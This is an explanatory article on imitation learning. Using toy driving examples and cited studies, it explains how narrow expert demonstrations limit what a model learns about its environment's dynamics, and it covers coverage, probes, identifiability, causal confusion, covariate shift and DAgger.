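# How the Narrowness of Expert Demonstrations Shapes What a Model Learns About Its Environment

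## Expert demonstrations, coverage and world models

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a model by example. Someone records an expert (a person or another program) doing a task well, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until it produces the same actions in the same situations. Engineers have trained robot arms, driving systems and game-playing programs this way. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning, and it helps turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

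Expert demonstrations are narrow because experts stay out of trouble. Someone who had only watched perfect driving would know a good deal about lanes, gaps and signals but would never have seen a skid. It is unclear how much they would know about what starts a skid, how the car moves during one, or which way to turn the wheel. The problem came up early in the history of self-driving vehicles. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a network at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted van by copying the driver. He noticed that the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of returning there after straying.

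What does a model learn about its environment from recordings of experts, and what changes when the recordings also include clumsy, aimless or exploratory behaviour?

### States, actions and behaviour cloning

A *state* s is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the road surface. An *action* a is what the driver does in that state. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′. On a dry road, a firm turn of the wheel almost certainly takes the car to the next stretch of the bend. On ice, the probability is spread over several outcomes, including sliding into the ditch.

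A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert produced. Often the driver has only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image, so the policy must use the history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from this general case.

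*Behaviour cloning* is the plainest form of imitation learning. Given a dataset D of states and the expert's actions in them, the algorithm looks for model parameters θ that minimise a loss, which Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write as

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log π_θ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the pairs (s, a) in D. Each term is the negative log-probability of the action the expert took. If the model gives that action a probability of 0.99, the term is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

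The sum runs only over states the expert visited, and the next state s′ does not appear in it. The recordings usually do contain the next state, and Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, shows how the same data can train a separate model of the transitions by maximising log P(s′ | s, a). Behaviour cloning has no such target, so a cloned policy learns about the consequences of actions only where that helps it predict what the expert does.

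### A road with five junctions

In a simple example, a road has five junctions. At each one, a driver can go forward or turn off, and turning off ends the trip. The expert wants to reach the far end, so they always go forward. Five junctions and two actions make ten state-action pairs, but the expert's recordings contain only five of them, however many trips are recorded.

*Coverage* is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions that matter for a given purpose. The expert's data cover everything needed to drive to the far end, but nothing about where the side roads go. The side roads are *off-path states*, which the expert rarely or never visits. Every junction appears in the data, so the gap shows only when one counts junctions and actions together.

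A model can bring its behaviour-cloning loss on this dataset to zero by going forward every time, without registering which junction it has reached. It would be a flawless driver on this road and would contain no information about the road at all. (A large network might well pick up more than it needs, but nothing in the loss makes it do so.)

A driver who tosses a coin at every junction fills in the missing pairs, but very unevenly. The chance of reaching the fifth junction is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16, and the chance of reaching the far end is one in 32. On a road with 20 junctions, about one trip in 524,000 would reach the last one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) makes the general point that a fully random policy covers actions very well, but only in the states it can reach. Expert data can therefore be a better source of information about places that take skill to reach.

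Researchers have standard ways to measure coverage. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts the unique state-action pairs in a dataset and divides by the count in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. Against a reference that contains all ten pairs, the expert scores 0.5 and the coin-tosser, given enough trips, scores 1. This measure ignores how often each pair appears, but the paper's theoretical measure, the entropy of the visits, accounts for it. By that measure, the coin-tosser's data are only as varied as an even spread over about 6.9 pairs, because just over half of its decisions happen at the first junction. The expert's figure is exactly five.

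### Skill, diversity, quantity and goals

"Expert" and "random" data differ in at least four ways. *Skill* is how well the agent that produced the data does what it is trying to do, *diversity* is the range of states and actions in the data, and *quantity* is how much data there is. The fourth difference is whether the agent is pursuing a goal at all. Studies often compare the two kinds of data and credit the result to only one of these differences.

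Four imaginary drivers, each making 100 trips down the five-junction road, show how these can vary independently. The expert and the coin-tosser drive as before. A learner aims for the far end but turns off by mistake one time in ten. A taxi driver takes passengers to each of the six possible endings equally often and never makes a mistake.

| Driver | Pursues a goal? | Trips reaching the far end | Decisions recorded | Pairs seen, of ten |
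|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Yes, always the same one | 100% | 500 | 5 |
| Learner | Yes, always the same one | 59% | about 410 | 10, almost surely |
| Taxi driver | Yes, a different one each trip | 17% | about 333 | 10 |
| Coin-tosser | No | 3% | about 194 | 10, with 92% probability |

Swapping the expert for the coin-tosser changes every column at once. Even a comparison that carefully matches the number of trips leaves the coin-tosser with well under half as many decisions. The taxi driver is the useful case, since those data are as skilled as the expert's and twice as wide. (Scoring the taxi driver by arrivals at the far end would miss this entirely, so the measure of skill has to fit the data-maker's own goal.)

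Belkhale and colleagues point out that researchers have used "data quality" to mean either the expert's proficiency or the coverage of states. In their experiments, more diverse states did not always help a cloned policy, and in several human-made datasets, policies often performed worse when the actions in each state were less consistent.

Skilled demonstrators can also differ in how diverse their demonstrations are. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compared ordinary experts with experts who could not see some of the information about the task. In one experiment, they inserted pegs with a robot arm. The blindfolded experts explored more of the state space to compensate for the missing information. Policies cloned from their demonstrations on three or four of ten peg shapes did better on the remaining shapes than policies cloned from fully informed experts. This is decent evidence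 that diversity helps even when demonstrators are highly skilled, although searching may also make demonstrations longer, in which case the amount of data increased too.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) compared two saved versions of the same robot policy. The two had similar average success, but one could succeed at least occasionally from more starting positions. They ran both the same number of times, added each version's successful runs to the original demonstrations, and trained a new policy on each enlarged dataset. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1% of the time with data from the broader version and 32.1% with data from the narrower one. On a mug-tidying task, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%. They attribute the difference to the narrower version repeatedly succeeding from the same easy starts. Sun and colleagues use "coverage" in a different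 sense, to mean the share of starting positions from which a *policy* succeeds at least once in many tries.

Whether coverage or trajectory quality matters more also depends on the learning method. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 6,750 training runs across six environments. Behaviour cloning was competitive with the best methods when the recorded trajectories scored highly, while deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from recorded rewards, needed wide coverage. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found coverage more important than trajectory quality when a reward-based method learned to schedule jobs. It attributes this to two peculiarities of scheduling: the reward at each step aligns exactly with the final objective, and all solutions have the same length. These two results in favour of coverage don't carry over to pure imitation,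 since a model that clones random actions will also act randomly. Broad data can therefore contain more information about the environment without making a model trained on them perform better.

Drivers' goals also affect the data. Suppose the recordings mix the expert with a second driver who always turns off at junction 3. Everyone recorded at junction 4 goes forward, but only because the second driver has already left. Cho analyses this as confounding, because when the expert's identity is hidden, a cloned policy learns partly how to respond to a place and partly which sort of driver tends to turn up there. The transitions are not confounded, since where the car goes after a turn does not depend on who turned the wheel. The coin-tosser has no purpose to infer, so a model can predict that driver's next action only as well as it knows which options exist.

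### Three meanings of "world model"

Zhu writes that the meaning of "world model" remains "surprisingly ambiguous" and that the term has come to include video generators, simulators and even policies. Here it means what a model has learned about the states of its environment and how actions change them, whether that knowledge is in a separate predictor or inside a policy. Researchers look for this knowledge in three ways, which can give conflicting results.

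The most literal test is *next-state prediction*. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, a "language world model" takes the history of an interaction and an agent's latest action, and generates what the environment would return, such as terminal output. A predictor that doesn't receive the action as an input, as Zhu explains, averages over whatever behaviour the data contain. If it were trained on the expert's trips down the five-junction road, it would be right every time on further expert trips (after junction 2 comes junction 3) but would not have learned that turning off was possible. A high score on expert data is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts the other five pairs.

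"World model" can also mean *a readable internal state*. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires that a simple function, typically a linear one, map the network's internal activity to a simplified description of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions. They also do not infer a world model from good performance, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and calling that a model of the game seems unhelpful.

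Narrow demonstrations can also prevent *consistent action when conditions change*. Pomerleau trained his network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but swerved from side to side when going the other way. When he examined the hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road and a heavy reliance on the ditch, which was now on the left. Following the road and following the ditch had produced the same steering in the training direction, so testing in that direction could not have distinguished them.

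A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) treats failure to encode the present state and failure to predict future states as distinct. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work in which language models represent game positions or geographical coordinates internally but are still fragile when the structure of the problem changes. Li and colleagues suspect that many networks combine a world model with brittle heuristics, as later work found in a network trained on the board game Othello.

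### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for a readable internal state with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. To probe a driving network on the five-junction road, a researcher would record its activations at each junction, label them with the junction's number, fit the probe, and test it on new trips.

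A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues at length. If the driver that always goes forward passes a numbered sign at each junction, a probe might read the number from activations close to the camera input, even though no later step depends on it.

The probe may also be computing the fact itself instead of reading it from the network. A common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well as the real one, the real one's score is little evidence that the network represents the fact. Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple probe fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network has merely passed the information along. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the fact may be present in a form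 too complicated for that probe.

An *intervention* is stronger evidence because it changes the activations and then measures what happens to the output. In an example Li and colleagues use, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

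Researchers can also erase a fact from the network's activations and check whether behaviour suffers. If a probe reads the fact along a direction w, replacing the activations h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w removes everything along that direction. Another test is to copy the relevant part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose a clone of the taxi driver is carrying a passenger who wants the side road at junction 5. If a researcher copies the "junction 5" component into the network at junction 2 and the car turns off early, the network was using its record of the car's position. The same change to a clone of the always-forward driver would not affect its driving.

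Erasing one fact can damage others or leave traces behind. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not prove the network did not use the fact, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A successful transplant is evidence that the representation influences the output, but the rest of the computation may remain unclear.

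## What expert data leave undetermined

Probes and interventions can only find what a network has learned in training, so it helps to know first what any learner could have learned from the recordings. Expert recordings can fit several different environments exactly, and when they do, neither a bigger network nor more recordings from the same expert will reveal which one is real.

### Two environments that fit the same recordings

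Suppose the state is a single number x, the distance a car has drifted from the middle of its lane, and the action is another number u, the steering correction. At each step the new drift is

x′ = ax + bu,

where a describes what happens to the drift if nobody steers, and b is the strength of the steering. The expert always follows the rule u = −0.7x. If the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, then x′ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, and the drift halves at every step.

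A rival environment with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 would produce identical expert recordings, because x′ = 0.85x − 0.35x = 0.5x there too. If someone lets go of the wheel (u = 0), a drift of 1 grows to about 6.2 after ten steps in the true environment but shrinks to about 0.2 in the rival, so anyone who had settled on the rival would wrongly think that the car straightens itself.

Every pair of values with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits equally well, so we can't even tell from the recordings which way the wheel turns the car. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the steering wheel does nothing, and with a = −0.2 and b = −1, it works backwards.

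On the five-junction road, the missing actions were easy to see because the expert never turned off. This gap is harder to spot because the expert visits many states and makes many different corrections. However, it never makes two different corrections from the same state. Bumps in the road would not close the gap, because they would change x but the expert's correction would still follow x exactly.

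### How a little variation separates them

Suppose the expert's hand shakes, so that u = −0.7x + v, where v is random and unrelated to x. Then

x′ = (a − 0.7b)x + bv.

Only the second term differs between the two environments. With x = 1 and v = 0.1, the next drift is 0.6 in the true environment and 0.55 in the rival. If the road also has random bumps, a regression can estimate b with a standard error of about σ/(s√N), where σ is the typical size of a bump, s the typical size of a shake, and N the number of steps. When bumps and shakes are both about 0.1, 400 steps give a standard error of 0.05, which is easily small enough to tell b = 1 from b = 0.5. If the shakes are a tenth of that size, the same precision takes 40,000 steps.

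Control engineers met this problem decades ago in factories, where they often had to measure a process while its controller was running. They call this *closed-loop identification* because the controller's actions depend on the output being measured. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the general form of the steering example. If the expert's rule is u = gx, adding any number γ to b and subtracting γg from a leaves the fit unchanged. In the steering example, γ = −0.5 turns the true environment into the rival. They point out that knowing g does not solve the problem, but knowing a would.

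One remedy is to add an extra input that is *persistently exciting*. The test for this property at order k stacks k successive values of the signal into a vector, multiplies the vector by its own transpose, and averages the resulting matrix over a long recording. The signal passes if the averaged matrix is positive definite, which roughly means that no fixed weighted sum of k successive values is always zero. A constant push passes at order one but fails at order two, because the difference between successive values is always zero. Independent random noise passes at every order. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a linear system becomes identifiable whatever the feedback rule if every control has its own extra input of this kind.

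They also prove that switching between controllers can identify the environment without any added perturbation. Suppose a second competent expert uses u = −0.9x. The drift shrinks to 0.3x in the true environment and 0.4x in the rival, and the two experts' recordings give two equations for two unknowns. Pooling experts can mislead a cloned policy, as Cho's analysis showed, but the pooled data may contain far more information about the environment than one expert's recordings.

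A single expert can also be informative if their rule is complicated enough. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for this when the rule is fixed, linear and noise-free and there is no extra input. For example, an expert who reacts one step late would reveal both a and b on a bumpy road, because the bumps keep the current drift from being a fixed multiple of the previous one.

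An engineer cannot tell from the recordings alone whether they are sufficient. Gustavsson and colleagues explain that under a fixed, noise-free linear rule, another, more complicated system will always fit the same inputs and outputs. To rule it out, the engineer has to know beforehand how complicated the real system is.

One of their results also counts against purely random data. They asked which experiment gives the most precise estimates when the output must stay within a fixed variance. For a simple first-order system, one optimal design was to control the system as tightly as possible and then add random noise up to the limit. Another was to alternate between two controllers. Except in a degenerate case, no input chosen without feedback did as well. When they limited the size of the input instead of the output, undirected input could match the other designs. This is a result about a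 very simple linear system, and the designer needs to know a good deal about that system to control it tightly. Still, it suggests that where mistakes are costly, skilled behaviour with deliberate variation can be a better source of information than aimless behaviour. (Adding noise to demonstrations is also a training method in its own right.)

### What a competent policy does reveal

The fact that a policy works may still reveal something about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem of 1970 does not prove that any successful controller must be a model of the system it controls, though it is often quoted as proof of this. The theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. A policy that takes the same action everywhere, like that of the driver who always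 goes forward, meets that condition.

Richens and colleagues prove something stronger about agents that can pursue many goals. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically, given its history and its current goal.
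- A goal is a sequence of up to d sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a firm turn on ice ends in the ditch. They offer the agent two ways to succeed over a long series of such turns: end in the ditch at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action shows which option it is pursuing. The researcher repeats the offer with different values of k, and the value at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability. The researcher needs to observe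 only the agent's behaviour, not its activations.

The guarantee is good for common events and poor for rare ones. For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. With only two sub-goals, even the bound for the common event is about 0.75, which is too large to rule out any estimate.

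The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such an agent gives no useful bound on any transition probability. The agent's preference for one action over another may show which is better, but it doesn't determine how likely either is to succeed.

The extraction method was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agent's training trajectory was lengthened, the agent became able to achieve longer goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d. This held even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the training trajectories came from a random policy, so the experiment is no evidence that an agent trained on expert demonstrations would contain an equally good model.

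The theorem suggests that narrow data are not enough to make an agent competent at many goals. If a dataset fits two environments that call for different behaviour, no learner can use it to become reliably competent in both. A clone of the steering expert may keep the car in its lane indefinitely, but its training data don't determine how to bring the car to a chosen point off the centre line, since that depends on a and b separately. The theorem applies to an agent once it is competent at many goals. It doesn't establish whether demonstrations can produce that competence, though demonstrations with varied goals, like the taxi driver's, look more promising than those with one.

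The optimal policy for a single goal provides only limited information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions. An observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

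There are mⁿ deterministic policies. Relabeling the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is optimal, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

An optimal policy for an environment with five states and two actions contains five bits of information about that environment. For an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, it contains about 46 bits, while a full description takes 1,900 independent probabilities. So an optimal policy always contains some information about its environment, but very little of what there is to know. The exact figures hold only if the observer has no prior reason to favour any action, which is rarely true of real environments.

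Recordings also contain the next states, so they can show the consequences of the actions the expert took. An observer can infer only that the other actions were no better for the expert's purpose, and even that requires knowing the purpose and assuming the expert was optimal. This inference can still be informative. Suppose the steering expert minimises a weighted sum of squared drift and squared steering effort. The rule u = −0.7x is optimal in the true environment if effort has about 1.8 times the weight of drift, and in the rival environment if it has about 0.6 times the weight. Someone who knew the expert's priorities could therefore tell the environments apart without perturbing the steering, but behaviour cloning does not make this inference.

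### Good policies from bad models

A policy can also succeed when the model behind it is badly wrong. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) show this in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* with the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When the pole is nearly vertical, four numbers describe its motion. They pick those numbers at random, find a simple feedback rule that stabilises the resulting imaginary pole, and apply the rule to the real one. The rule works surprisingly often, because a wide range of feedback rules stabilise the real pole.

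In the steering example, too, a wrong model can be harmless for one purpose and disastrous for another. Someone who believed in the rival environment and wanted to remove the drift in one step would choose u = −1.7x. In the true environment this gives x′ = −0.5x, so the car overshoots but still settles in the middle of its lane. But if the same person wanted to save effort, they would let go of the wheel, and the car would leave the road.

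Freeman and colleagues say that most real problems aren't this forgiving, and their harder experiments show more about what agents need to learn. They hid some of the observations from an agent, varying the share between experiments, and had a second network fill in the gaps. They trained both only to earn reward. In one task, the agent collected apples and avoided fires in a grid world. They examined a typical second network from this task, trained with an agent that saw the real grid about three quarters of the time. The network had learned to predict the results of moving down and right but not of moving in the other directions, which was enough for the task.

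### Adding next-state prediction to imitation

An obvious response is to also train the imitator to predict what happens next. Some recent robot systems, known as world-action models, first predict a future, such as the next few video frames, and then infer the action that leads to it. One might expect them to predict the consequences of actions better than a model trained only to copy the expert's actions.

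Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that with ideal training this makes no difference to what the system does. Let h be the history so far, y the future and a the action. The system draws a future with probability p(y | h) and then an action with probability p(a | h, y). Averaging over futures gives

Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

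which is exactly what behaviour cloning learns. Suppose that at some fork, 60% of the demonstrations go left and 40% go right. The world-action model imagines the left-hand road 60% of the time and steers left each time it does, so it also goes left 60% of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and a system that samples futures in proportion to their probability. If the system always chose the most likely future, it would go left every time. Yu accepts that real systems may benefit a good deal from predicting futures, because the extra target can produce better internal representations from limited data and lets developers train on ordinary video. Such a system could beat a plain clone on a benchmark without being any better at judging actions the expert never took.

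A planner instead uses predictions to compare the outcomes of the available actions and choose among them. A world-action model contains some of the information needed for this, because its two parts together determine p(y | h, a) for any action that sometimes appears in the data. But it has no information about the outcomes of actions that never appear. In the steering example, a network trained to predict x′ from x and u could learn any values of a and b that satisfy a − 0.7b = 0.5 and have zero error on the expert's data.

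Yu uses a simple example to measure how much reward a learner can lose because of the missing information. An expert always chooses an option with a reward of 0.5. A second option gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the demonstrations are the same in both. An imitator always takes the first option, so it loses up to 0.5 relative to the best choice. A learner restricted to the demonstrations can reduce that worst-case loss to 0.25 by choosing between the options with a coin toss, but no lower. Trying the second option once removes the loss, because it reveals which world the learner is in.

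### Cues that always occur together

Expert data can leave unclear which inputs the expert was responding to, as well as what effects actions have. A good driver brakes whenever a pedestrian steps out, so in the recordings a pedestrian ahead, a falling speed and a lit brake indicator on the dashboard nearly always occur together. An imitator has to work out which of them made the driver brake.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use the brake indicator as their main illustration. The light is an effect of braking, but a network can treat it as the cause. Suppose the recordings contain one 20-frame spell of braking in every 200 frames. A clone that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous frame is wrong only when the spell begins and just after it ends, so it matches the expert on 99% of frames. On the road it never brakes, because the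 light never comes on by itself. Held-out recordings from the same expert would not expose the problem, since the light and the braking go together there too.

They tested the idea in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions. In one, the input included the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The other version left out the number in the games and replaced the previous action with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the clones reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. The clones given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they had lower error than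 the others on the held-out data but scored worse when they played.

The researchers planted the misleading cue in these experiments. They cite more natural evidence from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
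| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, and de Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence for it. The evidence seems slightly weaker than that, because the results vary widely and nobody altered the history to check that the network was copying its own past motion. But earlier driving studies had found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

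To remedy this, they first train one network, hiding a random subset of the inputs each time and giving the network a record of which ones are hidden. With n inputs, the network contains 2ⁿ policies, each relying on a different subset of the inputs. They then search for the right subset, either by running some of the policies and recording the total reward or by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree.

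In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked there and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the imitator reaches. For similar results, DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not work, but running the policies raised performance in Pong and UpNDown to that of clones that used the same compressed images without the misleading number.

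The method depends on separating the input into meaningful parts. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 with rewards and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert. For the Atari games, they used a mixture of expert and random play to train the network that separates the image into parts, so that it would cover states the expert never reached. The method was meant to address the problem of narrow demonstrations, but it still needed some exploratory data.

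### When the expert knows more than the imitator

An imitator may also lack a cue that the expert used. Suppose an expert driver can feel ice through the steering wheel and turns firmly only on dry stretches, but the recordings contain nothing about the road surface. Every firm turn in the data is then safe. A model trained on this data could predict that firm turns are safe anywhere, and so fail to predict crashes on ice.

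Here the hidden fact affects both the action and what happens next, so the transitions are misleading. In Cho's case, the expert's hidden identity affected only the choice of action and left the transitions unconfounded.

Yu proves that expert data can leave the effects of actions undetermined even when the data cover the actions well. An expert picks one of two actions based on a coin toss that only the expert sees. The action might determine which of two outcomes follows, or the coin might determine it while the action has no effect. The expert's recordings are identical in both cases, with each action appearing half the time. But forcing the second action would produce the second outcome every time in the first case and half the time in the second.

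Missing information can also lead an imitator to misread its own behaviour. If the recordings of the taxi driver on the five-junction road leave out where the passengers asked to go, a perfect clone turns off at junction 1 on one trip in six, at junction 2 on one in five of the trips that get that far, and so on. It reaches all six endings equally often, as the driver does, but takes only one passenger in six to the right place.

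In the recordings, any passenger still in the car at junction 5 wants either the fifth side road or the far end. When the clone drives, this is true only a third of the time, because it passed the first four junctions by chance. A sequence model that predicts its next action from everything that came before will treat its own earlier choices as evidence of where the passenger wants to go. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses the general form of this mistake and calls the results "delusions". The mistake can affect any model that learns by predicting sequences if a hidden factor linked the expert's actions to what the expert observed.

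The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. After the clone drives past junction 1, it should infer nothing from having done so, but it should learn from what happens next, such as a passenger's objection. The clone cannot learn to do this from ordinary recordings alone. It also needs either a causal model or a teacher who can supply the action the expert would have taken. According to the paper, the problem disappears when there are no hidden factors, and it may be minor in many practical domains.

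### What later work has fixed

Researchers have found good remedies for particular kinds of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the expert's previous action. Its method assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, so it does not need to search through possible causes. It works from recordings alone, and in more realistic tasks than those of de Haan and colleagues, but it does not help when the misleading cue is something else.

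In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state, which the experimenter can choose, to help identify inputs that merely accompany the expert's actions. They then hide those inputs from the clone. The method needs no rewards and no further questions to the expert. They prove that under certain assumptions it never hides an input that influenced the expert, though they demonstrate it only on two simple control problems, a cart-pole and a simulated reaching arm.

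All these methods add something that the original demonstrations lack, whether rewards, answers from the expert, chosen starting states or advance knowledge of which cue to distrust. As the steering example suggests, if two explanations fit the recordings equally well, the information that separates them has to come from somewhere else.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) also describes the problem in newer systems, with driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot models that link actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Researchers still disagree about whether to call all of this causal confusion or simply covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and those the model encounters when it acts. The paper finds that each case has so far needed either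 its own fix or the expensive general remedy of asking the expert during training, and that nobody has shown a fix for one case to work for another.

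## How an imitator's errors take it into unfamiliar states

Covariate shift can start with an error too small to matter by itself. Suppose a clone of a careful driver turns the wheel slightly too little on a bend, and the car ends up half a metre to the right of where the driver would have been. As with Pomerleau's van, the demonstrations contain no view of the road from there, so training never showed the clone what to do. It may steer back if the view is similar enough to those it learned from. If it steers further out instead, the next view is even less familiar and another error is more likely.

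A driver's actions help determine what the driver sees next, so a mistake can affect later inputs. Ordinary classifiers don't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which one comes next.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a clone's errors can hurt its performance. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The clone's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

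Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state. If the clone and the expert start in the same state and encounter the same random events, they stay together until they first choose different actions. Let ε_t be the chance that they would choose differently at step t of the expert's run. These chances average ε over the T steps, so they sum to Tε, and the chance that the two have separated by any given step is at most Tε. In the worst case, the clone incurs the full cost of 1 at every step after they separate, and the expert incurs none. The clone's expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step, or T²ε over the whole task.

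With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing. A more specific assumption gives a more informative number. If the clone errs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, and one error ruins that step and all later ones, then step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99^t. The expected number of bad steps is

Σ (1 − 0.99^t) ≈ 37,

where t runs from 1 to 100. If the clone recovers at once from every error, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. These two clones have the same error rate on the expert's states, so a test on held-out demonstrations could not distinguish them.

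The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.001, a clone that never recovers has about 4.9 bad steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The expected number reaches the full T²ε when all the errors come at the start. If one run in ten goes wrong at the first of 100 steps and the clone otherwise copies the expert, its error rate is still 0.001, but the expected number of bad steps is 10.

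### More demonstrations of the same kind

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested clones in two video games. The first was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A linear model learned from a person's driving to turn a shrunken image of the screen into a steering angle. Recording more laps did not improve the clone. The person's laps were all very similar, so they contained little about how to recover from a mistake.

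The second game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the future. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone sometimes failed to jump in time and got stuck against the obstacle, because the demonstrations contained no example of what to do that close to one. Here too, the clone's performance stopped improving as the expert's data grew.

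### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new clone on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the clone that does best in validation.

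After 15 rounds of this, the clone never fell off the track in the kart game. In Mario, it learned to get past the obstacles because it had been stuck against them during training and the expert had shown which buttons to press.

DAgger made less difference when the model's outputs had little influence on its inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained the model with its own guesses at the previous letter, raised it to 85.5%.

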